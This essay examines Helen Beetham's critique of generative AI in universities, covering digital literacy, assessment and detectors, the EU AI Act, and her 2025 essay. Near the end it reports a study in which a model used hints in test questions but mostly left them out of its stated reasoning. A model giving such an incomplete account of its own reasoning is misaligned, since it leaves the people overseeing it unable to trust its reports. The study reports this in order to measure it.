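# Helen Beetham's critique of generative AI in universities and the AI industry

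## Work on digital literacy before ChatGPT, and the start of the newsletter

Helen Beetham is a UK researcher, lecturer and consultant in digital education who writes the newsletter "imperfect offerings". She spent more than two decades helping universities teach with technology, and since the arrival of ChatGPT she has become a prominent critic of generative AI in education. She made her strongest criticism in 2025 in *Artificial intelligence is the opposite of education*, where she asked whether the AI project, at least in its present commercial form, might be "the reversal of everything education stands for". If so, universities have no sensible middle course between adopting it and rejecting it. On this view, generative AI captures and devalues the shared ways of making knowledge that education exists to develop.

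### Generative AI and the student essay

Generative AI systems produce text, images, code or other media from patterns learned in large datasets. Chatbots such as ChatGPT use a kind called a large language model. A developer first trains the model on an enormous body of text. The model predicts the next word (strictly, the next fragment of a word), and a training program adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to make the right word more likely next time. The resulting model can continue text fluently but is not yet a useful assistant. People then write sample answers and rate the model's attempts, and further training makes it more likely to produce the kind of replies they preferred. Newer models are also trained on problems whose answers a computer can check.

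Beetham's own plain account, in *How not to talk about AI in education* (2024), follows roughly this order but focuses on the people involved: the writers whose words, many of them in copyright, go into the training data; the data workers who refine the model; the engineers who write its standing instructions; and the users, whose prompts may be used in later training. Beetham writes, loosely, that prompts generate text "matched to relevant areas of the training data", which sounds like a search through stored documents. A language model computes each next word from numbers set during training, and a chatbot that looks things up uses a separate search tool.

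OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 created an immediate problem for universities that assess by written work. Lecturers cannot watch students think, so they infer from a finished essay that the student did some thinking. Plagiarism software had partly supported that inference by comparing submissions with existing text, but a newly generated essay need not match any. In October 2026, the House of Lords Library's *Is AI weakening the value of a university degree?* (2026) was still reviewing concerns about what students learn and whether their assessments can be trusted. Others put more weight on the gains. *Adapting University Policies for Generative AI* (Beale, 2025) lists faster literature reviews, help with ideas, and assistance with coding and data analysis among the benefits to research.

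Beetham's critique of generative AI starts from the purpose of assignments. Beetham argues that teachers set them so that they and their students "have evidence that they are developing their own mental world" within the questions and methods of a discipline, not because the world needs more essays. This idea appeared in Beetham's work well before ChatGPT.

### Consultancy, research and teaching

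Beetham came to the subject from education technology. In an interview with Carles Vidal, *AI Can Fail You*, she recalled studying AI in the 1980s and working in the field, broadly speaking, since the 1990s. Since 2004 she has had a leading role in programmes run by Jisc, the UK body that provides digital services, advice and collective licence negotiation to universities and colleges. An older biography, Policy Review TV's *Helen Beetham*, describes her as advising universities on matters from learning environments to curriculum design. Her Berliner Gazette author page, *Helen Beetham*, also lists university clients in Europe, Africa and Australasia, and work for the EU, UNICEF, UNESCO and the Commonwealth of Learning, an intergovernmental body that promotes open and distance education. She also contributed to DigCompEdu, the EU's framework of digital competences for teachers.

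Beetham's best-known book is *Rethinking Pedagogy for a Digital Age*, a collection she edited with Rhona Sharpe, which Routledge published in 2007. According to TeachOnline.ca, the third edition, from 2019, covers learning analytics, curriculum change and newer theory from the education sciences. A companion volume, *Rethinking Learning for a Digital Age*, followed in 2010, and master's programmes have used both as set texts. Beetham has also developed and taught master's courses in education and learning design. She held a research post at the University of Wolverhampton, listed the University of Manchester as her affiliation by June 2024, and has a visiting fellowship at Bath Spa from October 2025 to September 2028.

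When Beetham spoke at Oxford in 2024, she was completing another book, according to the university's *Guest speaker* page. The book, *Teaching Critical Subjects in the Digital University*, is about developing students' critical digital literacies through the subjects they study. It seems not to have been published yet. The recent outputs on her University of Manchester profile don't include it, though they do include a May 2026 chapter on student writing as "passing" in a time of synthetic text, and another in press on critical perspectives in digital education research. Some of the book's likely material has appeared elsewhere. By 2024 Beetham had interviewed more than 50 academics about how they teach critically, and found that they used the methods and problems of their own disciplines to talk with students about technological change.

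### Literacy as something people do within a subject

The research that shaped Beetham's idea of digital literacy began with a 2009 Jisc project, Learning Literacies for the Digital Age, which she led with Allison Littlejohn and Lou McGill at Glasgow Caledonian University. The team reviewed the research literature and existing competence frameworks, and examined more than 40 examples of student support in UK universities, audits from 16 institutions and 60 strategy documents. Jisc's *Thriving in the 21st century* (2009), which announced the report, describes students who had to go to several offices for help, one-off training sessions held when nobody needed them, and academic staff who overestimated their students' digital abilities. Students also misjudged their own abilities, so voluntary help missed the people who most needed it.

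*Beyond competence* (Beetham, Littlejohn and McGill, 2012), first presented at a seminar in 2010, adopted the literacy scholar Brian Street's definition of literacies as "social practices of using codes for making and exchanging meanings". A practice belongs to a setting and gets much of its meaning from it. People acquire a practice through long exercise, as they do when learning to write or play an instrument, and develop their own style in it. Knowing where the buttons are in a piece of software is therefore not yet digital literacy, just as knowing how to form letters is not yet being able to write.

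They also expected performance to depend on the environment as well as the person, so that a skill would not simply transfer from one setting to another. The research they reviewed supported this, and it counted against the then popular notion of "digital natives", young people who had supposedly absorbed digital skills by growing up online. Students could be very confident on the internet but lack developed research skills, and they often had little idea how to use their own laptops for study. Some high achievers chose not to use technology for particular learning tasks. Finally, they expected literacies to keep changing with the technical and intellectual order around them, which makes any fixed list of skills go out of date.

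Beetham and colleagues therefore criticised competence frameworks, which list what a digitally able person can do. They granted that such lists had helped to establish digital skills as something every student is entitled to. But they argued that the lists encouraged universities to teach the skills separately from the subject and to treat students as having a deficit to correct. The lists also contained very little about how people improve. Beetham and colleagues argued that universities should instead set authentic tasks within the discipline and help students to form "a critical relationship with the technologies designed for our use".

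The evidence for the problem is stronger than the evidence for the proposed solution. The project documented how universities organised their support, but did not compare students taught in the two ways. It also relied heavily on specialist support staff, and the researchers acknowledge that their methods missed much good teaching within the disciplines, partly because academics who teach a literacy well often don't call it one.

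### The Jisc digital capability framework

Five years after that seminar, Beetham produced a framework for what Jisc calls digital capability, meaning the skills, practices and attitudes a person needs to live, learn and work in a digital society. She released the results in November 2015 in a post titled *Framing digital capabilities for staff*. The project was about university and college staff, though the package already included a profile for learners. The framework has six elements, which had been through a long consultation. The names and short glosses in the table come from Jisc's *Individual digital capabilities* page, and the last column puts each element in everyday terms.

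| Element | Jisc's gloss | What it means for a student |
|---|---|---|
| Digital proficiency and productivity | Functional skills | Using devices, software and online services with confidence, and choosing a tool that suits the job |
| Information, data and media literacies | Critical use | Finding and organising information, and judging data and media by who made them and how |
| Digital creation, problem solving and innovation | Creative production | Making things such as videos, websites or code, and answering questions by digital methods |
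| Digital communication, collaboration and participation | Participation | Working with other people online and taking part in networks |
| Digital learning and development | Development | Finding ways to learn with technology and keeping track of progress |
| Digital identity and wellbeing | Self-actualising | Managing an online presence and looking after health, safety and relationships |

Jisc's diagram has proficiency in a circle at the centre, with the other five around it. The word "self-actualising" is best known from the psychologist Abraham Maslow, who ranked human needs from bodily needs up to fulfilling one's potential. Beetham and Sharpe had earlier based a pyramid of digital literacy on Maslow's model, as Beetham explains in *The development of our digital capabilities framework* (2020), a set of talks that Jisc published.

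A public health student writing about whether teenagers are vaping more might find a news story with an alarming chart. Proficiency would be enough to download the figures and redraw the chart. The second element, information, data and media literacies, also involves tracing the chart to the survey behind it, checking whether the survey used the same question with the same age group each year, noticing that the vertical axis starts well above zero, finding out who paid for the work, and deciding how much weight to give the figures in the argument. A history student working on the same element would need quite different knowledge. If a search of digitised newspapers turns up no mention of a strike, the papers may have ignored it, the scanning software may have misread the print, or nobody may have digitised the one local paper that covered it. Only someone who is learning history is likely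 to know to consider these possibilities.

The framework is compatible with the idea of situated practice. Jisc says that what it means to be digitally capable depends on a person's role, subject and career, and it offers separate profiles for students, teachers, researchers, librarians and others. In her 2015 post, Beetham presented everything except the six elements as examples, "not meant to be definitive", and invited readers to adapt them.

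It is less clear whether institutions use it in that spirit. Beetham's biographies call the framework widely used, and university web pages partly support this. The University of Bristol's *Digital capabilites* page starts from Jisc's definition and notes that the importance of each capability may vary by discipline. The University of Manchester's *Digital Skills* page calls the framework a "sector-standard model for measuring our individual digital capabilities". Measuring individuals against a standard is close to what the 2010 paper warned about, though any successful framework will probably be used this way. Beetham has not disowned the work. Asked about AI-ready graduates in Pondering AI's *The Nature of Learning with Helen Beetham* (2025), she replied that she was "very much there for critical digital literacy" and cited the framework as proof, though she has since become a critic of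 much of what is called AI literacy.

### Surveillance in university teaching

By the time of the pandemic, Beetham was writing less about students' digital skills and more about how universities used technology on students. *Surveillance Practices, Risks and Responses in the Post Pandemic University* (Beetham, Collier and colleagues, 2022) examined the data that institutions collect on students and staff. Beetham and her seven co-authors, who worked in Canada, South Africa, the UK and the US, argued that the rush to online teaching in 2020 had led universities to sign contracts with software companies quickly, and that emergency measures risked becoming permanent.

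Their main concern was trust. They argued that a university that runs every essay through plagiarism software treats every student as a likely cheat, and that a more adversarial relationship may provoke more cheating. In one of the paper's short illustrative cases, an institution used the software only to investigate possible problems that had already come to light. Its administrators had heard that routine scanning elsewhere drove anxious students to "free plagiarism checkers", many of them thinly disguised fronts that contract cheating services used to gather data. They made a similar point about software that logs students' activity on learning platforms. If a university counts only what it can log, reading, thinking and unstructured discussion start to look like inactivity. Each new system also makes the university more dependent on an outside company for part of its core work.

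This position was milder than Beetham's later one on AI. Beetham and colleagues state that data has a place in higher education and that monitoring is not always oppressive. They cite evidence that learning analytics can improve student success and retention, as well as evidence that its efficacy is still disputed. They mostly do not address whether the tools work, and their illustrative cases are meant to prompt discussion, so the paper cannot show how common the harms are. It does raise several themes that Beetham would later apply to ChatGPT, including dependence on vendors and the division of academic work into pieces that software or cheaper staff can take over.

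### "Imperfect offerings"

Beetham publishes the newsletter on Substack. It was running by January 2024, when she posted a follow-up to a keynote on AI and ethics she had given the month before. It consists mostly of long essays, often in series and with many links, on AI, education and the politics of the technology industry. She also uses it to document research in progress. The essays are polemical, and she presents them as provisional, calling them "imperfect thoughts" and asking readers for counter-arguments. Some readers pay to support the work.

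A podcast under the same name began on 9 January 2025 with Dan McQuillan, a lecturer at Goldsmiths who wrote *Resisting AI*. Eight more episodes had followed by mid-July, most about an hour long and with extensive reading lists. The listing for Beetham's *imperfect offerings podcast* describes the contents as "not always fully formed but never auto-completed". Guests have included Audrey Watters, who writes on the history of teaching machines, and Kathryn Conrad, an English professor at the University of Kansas who drafted a bill of rights for AI in education. Most guests share Beetham's misgivings about AI to some degree. The July episode was with Doug Belshaw, an old friend and sparring partner who has his own digital literacy framework. They discussed whether such frameworks are still relevant and disagreed about several things.

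Most of the newsletter's identifiable readers work in education or write about educational technology. The Guardian/Observer has recommended it to a wider public for its "wise and thoughtful" critique of generative AI. Stephen Downes, who has written about online learning for many years, summarised the 2025 essay for his own readers and objected that AI itself was neutral, though hyper-capitalism could well be hostile to human values.

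## Ethics, assessment and the case for shared university models, 2023–2024

In 2023 and 2024, before she argued that universities had no middle course, Beetham thought that some uses of generative AI could help students and that universities would probably have to deal with the big commercial suppliers in some way, preferably acting together. Her main statement of this position was a keynote on 12 December 2023 to the winter summit of the Association for Learning Technology, a UK professional body. Later that month she answered the audience's questions in a newsletter post, *Whose ethics? Whose AI?*.

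### Who can act ethically

The argument is partly a reply to the Russell Group, an association of 24 research-intensive UK universities, which had published its *Principles on the use of generative AI tools in education* in July 2023. Under the five principles, the universities commit to helping students and staff become AI-literate, equipping staff to support students' use of AI, adapting teaching and assessment to include "the ethical use of generative AI" and equal access, upholding academic integrity, and sharing good practice.

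The full document is fairly candid about harms. In it the Russell Group warns of bias, errors and risks to privacy, and mentions developers who outsourced data labelling to low-wage workers in poor conditions. It makes users accountable for the accuracy of whatever they take from a tool. It also warns them that ethics codes "may not be embedded within all generative AI tools", and that users may not find this easy to check. (The wording bothered Downes, who pointed out that "may not" could mean "might not" or "must not".)

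In *AI literacy and Schrödinger's ethics* (2023), Beetham compared these codes to Schrödinger's cat, which is neither clearly alive nor clearly dead until somebody opens the box. If students cannot find out whether a company follows a code, the code cannot guide their choices. In the keynote, she went further and argued that universities were asking individuals to use AI ethically when most students and lecturers did not know how companies made their products and had no better product to choose. The main duty therefore fell on the universities and colleges that provide the systems, and on the bodies that regulate those institutions.

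This is a good objection to how the principles handle known harms. A student who learns that badly paid people labelled the training data still does not know whether that is a reason to avoid the tool. Beetham also asked who would protect someone who made the wrong judgement or publicly objected to a product, as critics of the exam-monitoring company Proctorio had before it sued them. Kathryn Conrad, who was then revising the AI bill of rights for education, replied that the post was one of the best analyses of the principles.

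Beetham's criticism is less convincing as a description of the whole Russell Group document, which also commits universities to training, fair access and regular review. And people who cannot inspect a model can still decide what to use it for and whether to check its answers. Beetham partly conceded this by going on to advise individual teachers. According to Lancaster University's *Ethics and AI*, an attendee's account, students at the same summit wanted clearer rules and more consistent guidance across departments and universities. The Russell Group, however, had left departments to apply policy in their own context.

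### An open ecosystem

Beetham wanted universities and colleges to build and maintain their own models, or at least to join open projects where they could check how others had built the models. Universities had acted together before. When Turnitin, which sells plagiarism-detection software, added an AI detector to its standard service in April 2023, the university IT association UCISA negotiated an opt-out and many universities took it. Beetham expected that without cooperation, rich universities would build models while the others fell behind, and technology companies would take over the separate projects. She proposed a commons of tools, data and expertise, shared with other public bodies such as those in heritage. Academics already had long experience of open standards and open publishing, and developers were releasing open models that could run on a laptop.

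Simon Buckingham Shum, a researcher in educational technology, objected on LinkedIn that universities lack the computing resources. He drew on Meredith Whittaker's essay about the technology industry's capture of academic AI research. Beetham answered that universities could contribute to public infrastructure alongside the culture and heritage sectors, as in projects in Sweden, Finland and the Netherlands. She admitted that she did not fully understand the technical challenges and was unsure that the result would be truly independent. But she thought that building openly and at scale would shift the balance towards the public interest and make some of the ethical problems easier to see.

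Her answer deals with who might pay, but it leaves open whether the models would be good enough. Students with a leading commercial chatbot on their phones are unlikely to switch to a weaker one just because its training data are cleaner. One of Beetham's slides, a chart of researchers moving from universities to companies, adds to the doubt. Downes (2024), in *Whose ethics?*, found the post "pretty reasonable" and singled out this chart, which he took to show academia's almost complete withdrawal from building AI. Such a withdrawal gives universities a reason to rebuild that capacity but also makes it doubtful that they can.

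In the meantime, Beetham wrote, there "may be no way to avoid some relationship with the big commercial models", and universities could negotiate it collectively, as they do for other subscriptions through bodies such as Jisc. This seems to conflict with a call she endorsed in the same post to resist partnerships with big technology companies. She may have meant to distinguish buying a service from letting the supplier shape the work, but she did not say so. Campus licences later made this a practical question for universities.

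Some shared work has followed on a smaller scale. McIlwhan, George-Briant and colleagues, from five Scottish universities, describe using a common set of Scottish principles to explore an ethical approach to generative AI. In Canada, BCcampus has an open project called Opterna, with research, testing and workshops planned through 2028. Its aims include student agency and community participation, which makes it closer to what Beetham had in mind.

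### What counts as high risk under the EU AI Act

Beetham supported her case with the EU's AI Act, which she said classified "all AI systems in education as high risk". Suppliers would then have to meet requirements on risk assessment, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and security, and she doubted that the models universities were using met them.

Her description is too broad. The EU AI Act's *Annex III* lists four educational uses. The examples in the table come from the European Commission's *Education and vocational training* guidance.

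| Listed use | Example inside the category | Example outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding admission or assigning people to institutions | Software that evaluates applications | A chatbot that answers questions about entry requirements |
| Evaluating learning outcomes | Software that proposes grades for work that counts | A language app that students choose to use for themselves |
| Assessing the level of education a person should receive | A tool that places new students in beginner or advanced classes | Course suggestions intended only for the student |
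| Monitoring tests for cheating | Exam monitoring by facial recognition and keystrokes | A check of homework for plagiarism against a database |

A student's use of ChatGPT to explain a theory is therefore outside the list, while a university's use of software to propose exam grades is inside it. Even within the four categories, the Act exempts some systems that do only preparatory or narrow procedural work. Beetham's July post quoted narrower wording from the 2021 draft and wrongly stated that the final Act was voluntary. The Commission's homework example also matters for her argument on cheating, because by the same reasoning AI detectors for coursework probably fall outside the high-risk rules. Those rules would then do little for a student whose essay a detector wrongly flags.

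These duties do not yet apply. An amending regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026 moved their start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, National Law Review reports. The European Commission said that technical standards and other support needed to be ready first. In any case, the Act is more a model than binding law for a UK university teaching students at home.

### Advice to teachers

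Beetham offered her teaching advice tentatively and said it was not based on any evaluation with students. She opposed both banning the private use of chatbots and making unreasonable demands on students to account for their use. She thought language models could be useful as "translators, or transposers". A student might paste in a paragraph, ask for it in another style, and notice what else it could be saying. She preferred enterprise or closed versions for this because companies might reuse the text for training. She added that annotation tools and mind maps could serve a similar purpose.

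Beetham warned teachers against assuming that what worked for them would work for students. Experienced writers know roughly what they want and can rewrite a prompt until they get it. Beginners have neither the established practice nor the concepts to judge the result, and getting them to a good result quickly might delay their developing either.

Lorna Campbell, an open education writer who had summarised the summit on her blog, was somewhat more hopeful. Beetham agreed with her that students were already using the tools in varied and creative ways, and that AI could open conversations about what it means to learn. She was less convinced by Campbell's suggestion that AI tools could reduce the effects of systemic inequities. Another speaker, Olatunde Durowoju of Liverpool Business School, had described possible benefits for students who have disabilities, are learning in a second language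 or have caring responsibilities. Beetham thought the question needed a lot more research.

Beetham thought it made sense for lecturers to require students to use AI if the students were studying what they gained and lost by writing with it, or looking for a model's biases. In most other cases, she agreed with Conrad's bill of rights that students should have alternatives. She called these "spaces of principled refusal" and wanted teachers to fill them with a range of writing prompts and challenges, in different media, that would give students more confidence in their own voice.

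Beetham wrote that students were using AI in assignments and would continue to, and that no reliable method could detect it. She said universities that claimed otherwise were "lying to students". She argued that relying on detectors would also damage trust and lead students to spend time or money making their work detection-proof. She proposed "accountable assignments", in which students develop their own interests, positions and purposes. She also wanted more emphasis on time on task. Students might write or present live, though not under exam conditions, or develop a piece through several versions with new prompts and review points.

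A geography lecturer might normally set a 2,000-word essay on why high streets are declining, which a chatbot can write in a minute. Under Beetham's approach, each student might instead choose a street they know. In week two, students write for twenty minutes about what has changed there, then swap questions. In week five, they bring a count of empty shops and two sources to a short review, where the lecturer adds a complication, perhaps a nearby street with similar rents and no empty shops. Later, they compare three versions of one paragraph. Some ask a chatbot for the rewrites, while those who prefer not to use one ask classmates. Everyone explains which version changed the meaning, and students give a five-minute talk to accompany the finished essay.

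A determined student could still generate the final text, but by then the lecturer has seen much of the student's thinking. But with 200 students, the talks alone would take almost 17 hours of staff time. Beetham granted that teachers of large classes have less time to get to know each student's work, but thought they could still find time for conversations about writing.

She also wanted universities to stop promoting "prompt engineering", or wording requests to a chatbot, as an important skill. She expected it to matter about as much for graduate employment as writing HTML, because software would offer ready-made prompts as buttons and menus. She wanted universities to update their teaching of search skills instead, so that students would learn what search algorithms hide, how search companies make money, how to look for something they cannot yet name, and how to use the collections their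 libraries pay for.

### Detection and prompting since 2023

Beetham was right that students would go on using AI. In July 2023 she guessed, from conversations with students and young people, that perhaps close to 100% were using it to help with assignments. *Is the avalanche (finally) coming?* (Ransom, 2025) puts AI use among UK students at 66% in November 2023 and 92% in December 2024. Her guess was probably too high when she made it, but it was close by December 2024.

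When 92% of students use AI, it is hardly worth asking whether a particular student has used it. The lecturer needs to know what the student used it for, and a finished text is poor evidence of that. One student may have had the ideas and let a chatbot polish the wording, while another took the ideas from a chatbot and put them in their own words. A detector that looks for machine-like prose could easily flag the first student and miss the second.

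The claim that no detector is reliable may not stay true, since both detectors and models keep changing. But even a fairly accurate detector can harm many students. If it wrongly flagged one honest essay in a hundred, a university that scanned 50,000 honest essays would flag 500. Plagiarism can often be checked against an original source, but these students would have no such source to settle the matter. So there would still be a case against relying on detectors even if they improved a good deal. The charge of lying would not apply to a university that published its detector's error rate and treated a flag as a reason to talk to the student.

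In *RCN Education conference*, an April keynote at a Royal College of Nursing event, Rowe (2026) argued that AI had not changed the requirements of assessment, "only the evidence we were using to meet them". On this view, written work is no longer reliable evidence of learning. This is an argument rather than a measured result, but it is close to Beetham's remark that if essays stop being reliable signs of learning, teachers must find different ones. Rowe wanted structural changes, while Beetham had suggested that the remedy might be "as simple as rebalancing assessment rubrics", which now looks optimistic.

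Her forecast about prompting has held up in part. Chatbots now handle loosely worded requests well, so tricks of phrasing matter less. But graduates may well need to work with these systems. An article from ISE, the Institute of Student Employers, describes an index that compares 44 kinds of work activity with the abilities of large language models. A task counts as exposed if a chatbot can cut the time it takes by at least a quarter, and white-collar and graduate jobs feature prominently. The index measures possible time savings, so it is weak evidence of which skills employers will want. Still, someone using AI for such work needs the subject knowledge that Beetham wanted students to build first, both to know what to ask for and to judge the answer.

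### Tedious work

Beetham had discussed graduate jobs earlier in 2023 in a post called "Luckily, we love tedious work". Belshaw quotes its conclusion in *AI and bullshit jobs*. Beetham wanted universities to prepare students for human problems such as climate change, inequality and the crisis of care, rather than offer a curriculum "for AI". Those problems would need humanities graduates as well as scientists and engineers. She thought ChatGPT's abilities resembled what the anthropologist David Graeber called bullshit jobs, jobs that do not need doing. "If AI can 'do' your job," she wrote, "you deserve a better job."

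This is a memorable line but a weak inference. According to the ISE article, generative AI is strongest where people must read, synthesise and communicate information. Much of that work is useful. A solicitor's summary of a case file does not become pointless because a chatbot can draft it faster. Dull work can also teach people something. An article from LSI, the London School of Innovation, argues that junior staff used to learn how a business worked by doing first drafts, basic research and checking, often tedious tasks. Beetham defends the student essay for much the same reason, so she would have to explain why that defence applies at university and not in a first job.

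She also argued in 2023 that talk of automation hid much human labour. In *Labour in the middle layer* she wondered how much of a chatbot's fluency came from data workers and how much from prediction. Elsewhere she concluded that automation was "a way of restructuring and disciplining future labour" and was not inevitable. Downes called this "true and false". He compared the data workers to builders, because both make something that lasts, and thought that restructuring work in this way leads almost inevitably to automation. His comparison fits the technology better, because a trained model can answer any number of users without a person composing each reply. That does not excuse bad pay or conditions for the people who helped to train it.

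### How to talk about AI

Beetham's March 2024 article for the London School of Economics, *How not to talk about AI in education*, is mainly about vocabulary. The official definition of AI covers everything from rule-based programs to ChatGPT, and research on AI in education includes timetabling software as well as automated tutors. Beetham therefore suggested treating AI as a "socio-technical project", a long effort to reorganise work around certain machines, rather than a single technique with proven uses in education. She objected to the word "intelligence" because statistical measures of it have a history in eugenics and segregation, and to calling a chatbot an author or collaborator because it cannot take responsibility for its words. She noted that the journal *Nature* does not credit language models as authors.

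The point about responsibility holds however capable the models become, but her claims about their limits have held up less well. She wrote that there was no general problem-solving capacity that could easily be applied to new kinds of problem, and that language models, once built into search and online content, would not have "engaged in any new reasoning". General-purpose models have since solved open problems in mathematics. One reader of the article agreed that universities needed an open debate about value and purpose, but thought disciplines use and teach with texts so differently that they will inevitably want to use AI differently. This helps explain why a single policy is hard to agree on, and it would also complicate any shared system.

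In June 2024 Beetham gave a keynote at Oxford on the history behind this vocabulary. The slides, *University learning in an age of 'artificial intelligence'* (2024), begin with Charles Babbage, the nineteenth-century designer of calculating machines, who observed that dividing up mental work, like manual work, lets an employer buy exactly the amount of skill each step requires. They then cover Alan Turing's "child machine", which he trained with rewards and punishments, the rule-based systems of later decades, and today's statistical models. Researchers repeatedly built machines on ideas about how people learn. Beetham worried that educators would then adopt the machine versions of those ideas, and come to see their work as sorting people and optimising their behaviour. She contrasted this with theories in which people learn through relationships and from a particular position in the world.

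The slides also include some failed predictions. In 1970 Marvin Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence within eight years, and in 1990 the developers of the Cyc system expected every computer to be running it by 1999. These failures justify caution about confident forecasts, but they do not show that later ones will fail. Ray Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI by around 2029, also on the slides, is not due for about three years.

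The last part of the talk was titled "Towards AI realism". The slides don't define the phrase, but the abstract in the University of Oxford's *View slides from keynote presentations* describes Beetham as a critic of "AI fantasy and fatalism" who wanted teachers to see their own disciplines as adequate resources for helping students through disruption. Realism here seems to have meant believing neither the industry's promises nor a story of inevitable decline. By March 2025 she was using the phrase quite differently. *Reclaiming Pedagogical Agency in the Age of AI Realism* (Wheeler, 2025) describes a podcast conversation in which Beetham and Audrey Watters criticised "AI realism", which Wheeler connects with the belief that AI in education is inevitable.

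## The claim that AI is the opposite of education, 2025

By the summer of 2025, Beetham no longer expected universities to reach acceptable terms with the AI industry. She published *Artificial intelligence is the opposite of education* no later than 10 July, when Downes (2025) listed it in his daily newsletter. She complained that a good academic is always supposed to "plot a middle course between naked power and poor thought", even when the largest companies in history are on one side and "thoughtful people with arguments" are on the other.

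The essay was the first in a series. Its headings include learning, teaching, freedom and education as a right, but it develops only three arguments, about truth, reasoning and expertise. At least one more part followed, later that summer or afterwards. Reletter's page for *imperfect offerings* lists it as "Superintelligent research", and it begins with a researcher's claim in a TED talk that AI could complete a PhD in seconds.

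### Truth

People decide what to believe together, by collecting evidence, arguing over it and holding one another to what they have said. Beetham argues that generative AI draws attention and money away from this work and produces reworked versions of what people have already written. She therefore sees little use in telling students that "AI may be wrong". She thinks that if the university keeps recommending the tool, the warning teaches them that error doesn't matter.

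As evidence, she cites AAAI, a scientific society for AI research, which reported that the best OpenAI and Anthropic models answered fewer than half the questions correctly in a test in December 2024. The test was SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Its designers at OpenAI chose questions that their models of the time tended to get wrong, and the models tested answered without a search tool. The score therefore doesn't measure how often a chatbot gets an ordinary question wrong.

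A more useful measure is how often a model guesses when it lacks the answer. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly ("OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...", November 2026). If it got 60 questions out of 100 right, it would give wrong answers to about 24 of the others and decline about 16. In October the firm had measured a rate of only 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Beetham is right that a leading model can still guess often, but the gap suggests that developers have a good deal of control over this.

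She also offers a deeper explanation, which is wrong as she states it. She writes that machine learning relies on Bayesian probability, and that this expresses the value of a bet, whereas the "frequentist" probability taught in school expresses the probability of something being true. That is nearly the reverse of the usual distinction. To a frequentist, a probability is how often something happens over many repetitions, such as heads in a long run of coin tosses. To a Bayesian, it is a degree of belief in a claim. Bayes' rule gives the new belief in a hypothesis H after evidence E:

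P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Suppose a lecturer thinks there is a 10% chance that a chatbot wrote an essay, and a detector flags 80% of chatbot essays and 5% of human-written ones. Out of 1,000 essays like this, it would flag 80 of the 100 generated ones and 45 of the 900 human-written ones. After a flag, the lecturer's probability should be 80/125, or 64%. A strict frequentist would report the detector's error rates but give no probability for this essay, because a chatbot either wrote it or didn't. Bets can be used to measure belief, since someone who is 64% sure should be willing to pay up to 64p for a ticket that pays £1 if a chatbot wrote the essay.

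Most language models aren't fully Bayesian. A Bayesian would keep many possible settings of the model, each with its own probability, while developers normally look for one good setting. Standard training also doesn't bet different states of the model against each other, as Beetham says it does. But her point can be made better without any theory of probability. When a model learns to predict text, a popular mistake may be a very likely continuation. Later training can correct this where a person or program checks the answers.

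### Reasoning and explanation

Beetham's second argument is that people cannot examine and challenge how generative AI reaches a conclusion. Scholars are often wrong, but their colleagues can check their reasoning and dispute it. AI companies keep their data and much of the human work behind their models secret, and researchers have only laborious ways of tracing how a model gets from a prompt to an answer. In the earlier essay *Turing's unreliable test*, Beetham compared these methods to taking echo soundings of an ocean floor.

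Beetham calls the models "new regimes for coordinating the work of reason" rather than simply unreasonable. People collect and label the data, rate the answers and write sample explanations, and then users check and correct the output. But unlike members of a university department or a local history group, these people cannot see the whole process or talk to one another. This objection is more interesting than the claim that machines cannot reason, and it would hold even if they could. It probably overstates how much of the reasoning comes from data workers, since developers also train models on problems that a computer can mark.

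Beetham relies on two papers from Apple for her claim that models do not reason at all. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Mirzadeh and colleagues, changed the names and numbers in school maths problems or added an irrelevant remark. One problem about picking kiwis over several days mentioned that five of them were smaller than average, and some models subtracted the five. Such remarks cut scores by up to 65%, and the researchers suggested that models were reproducing reasoning steps from their training data.

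*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee and colleagues, tested AI models on puzzles that can be made harder one step at a time. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of n discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. On easy puzzles, reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, often kept searching after they had found the answer. They did better than ordinary models on medium puzzles, but both kinds failed completely on the hardest.

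Alex Lawsen's reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), pointed out that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution and that writing out every move can exceed a model's output limit. The Tower of Hanoi with fifteen discs takes 32,767 moves, though a short program can produce them all. Apple's results do show a serious weakness, which is that a model can be unreliable over a long sequence of steps. But they don't show that the model isn't reasoning, since a person can also reason through a puzzle and make a mistake at move 600.

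Results from 2026 largely refute the idea that models can only repeat steps they have seen. An internal Anthropic model settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces, by finding a counterexample. "Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?" (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026) reported that proof-checking programs accepted a formal version. In "TheoPhysEval" (Chandra et al., October 2026), GPT-6 Astra got 49 of 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics right. Several of its answers had at first looked wrong because the human solutions contained errors.

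Machine-checked proofs also meet part of the objection about accountability. The checker tests every step, so nobody has to trust the model or know how it found the argument, though mathematicians still need to confirm that the formal statement says what they meant. Most university subjects have no equivalent, and no program can verify an explanation of why a strike failed. Even in the sciences, people may struggle to check AI-generated ideas as fast as they are produced. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating these ideas the biggest question for policymakers and funders.

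Beetham also has good reason to distrust a model's account of its own reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put hints in test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its account mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. For teaching, though, it may not matter much whether the account is accurate. Beetham wants students to work out explanations for themselves, and a chatbot's explanation can deprive them of that practice however good it is.

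### Expertise as data work

Beetham's third argument draws on the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of early AI, who held that experts rely not only on facts and rules but also on practised routines, remembered cases, trained perception and a sense of what is worth doing. In *After Expertise*, Beetham describes what she thinks the industry does with the part of this expertise that people can write down.

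First, data workers, many of them graduates, rank a model's answers and write better ones. Customers then supply their own expertise through long prompts and document collections, which software searches for passages to add to each request. A law firm might spend months sorting twenty years of contracts for such a system. Its senior lawyers would check the system's drafts, and the firm would hire fewer trainees and pay a subscription for a service that its own files had made useful. Beetham says that professions will have to lease their knowledge back. The firm would still own its contracts, so her claim fits best where the supplier is allowed to train on them or the firm cannot easily switch systems.

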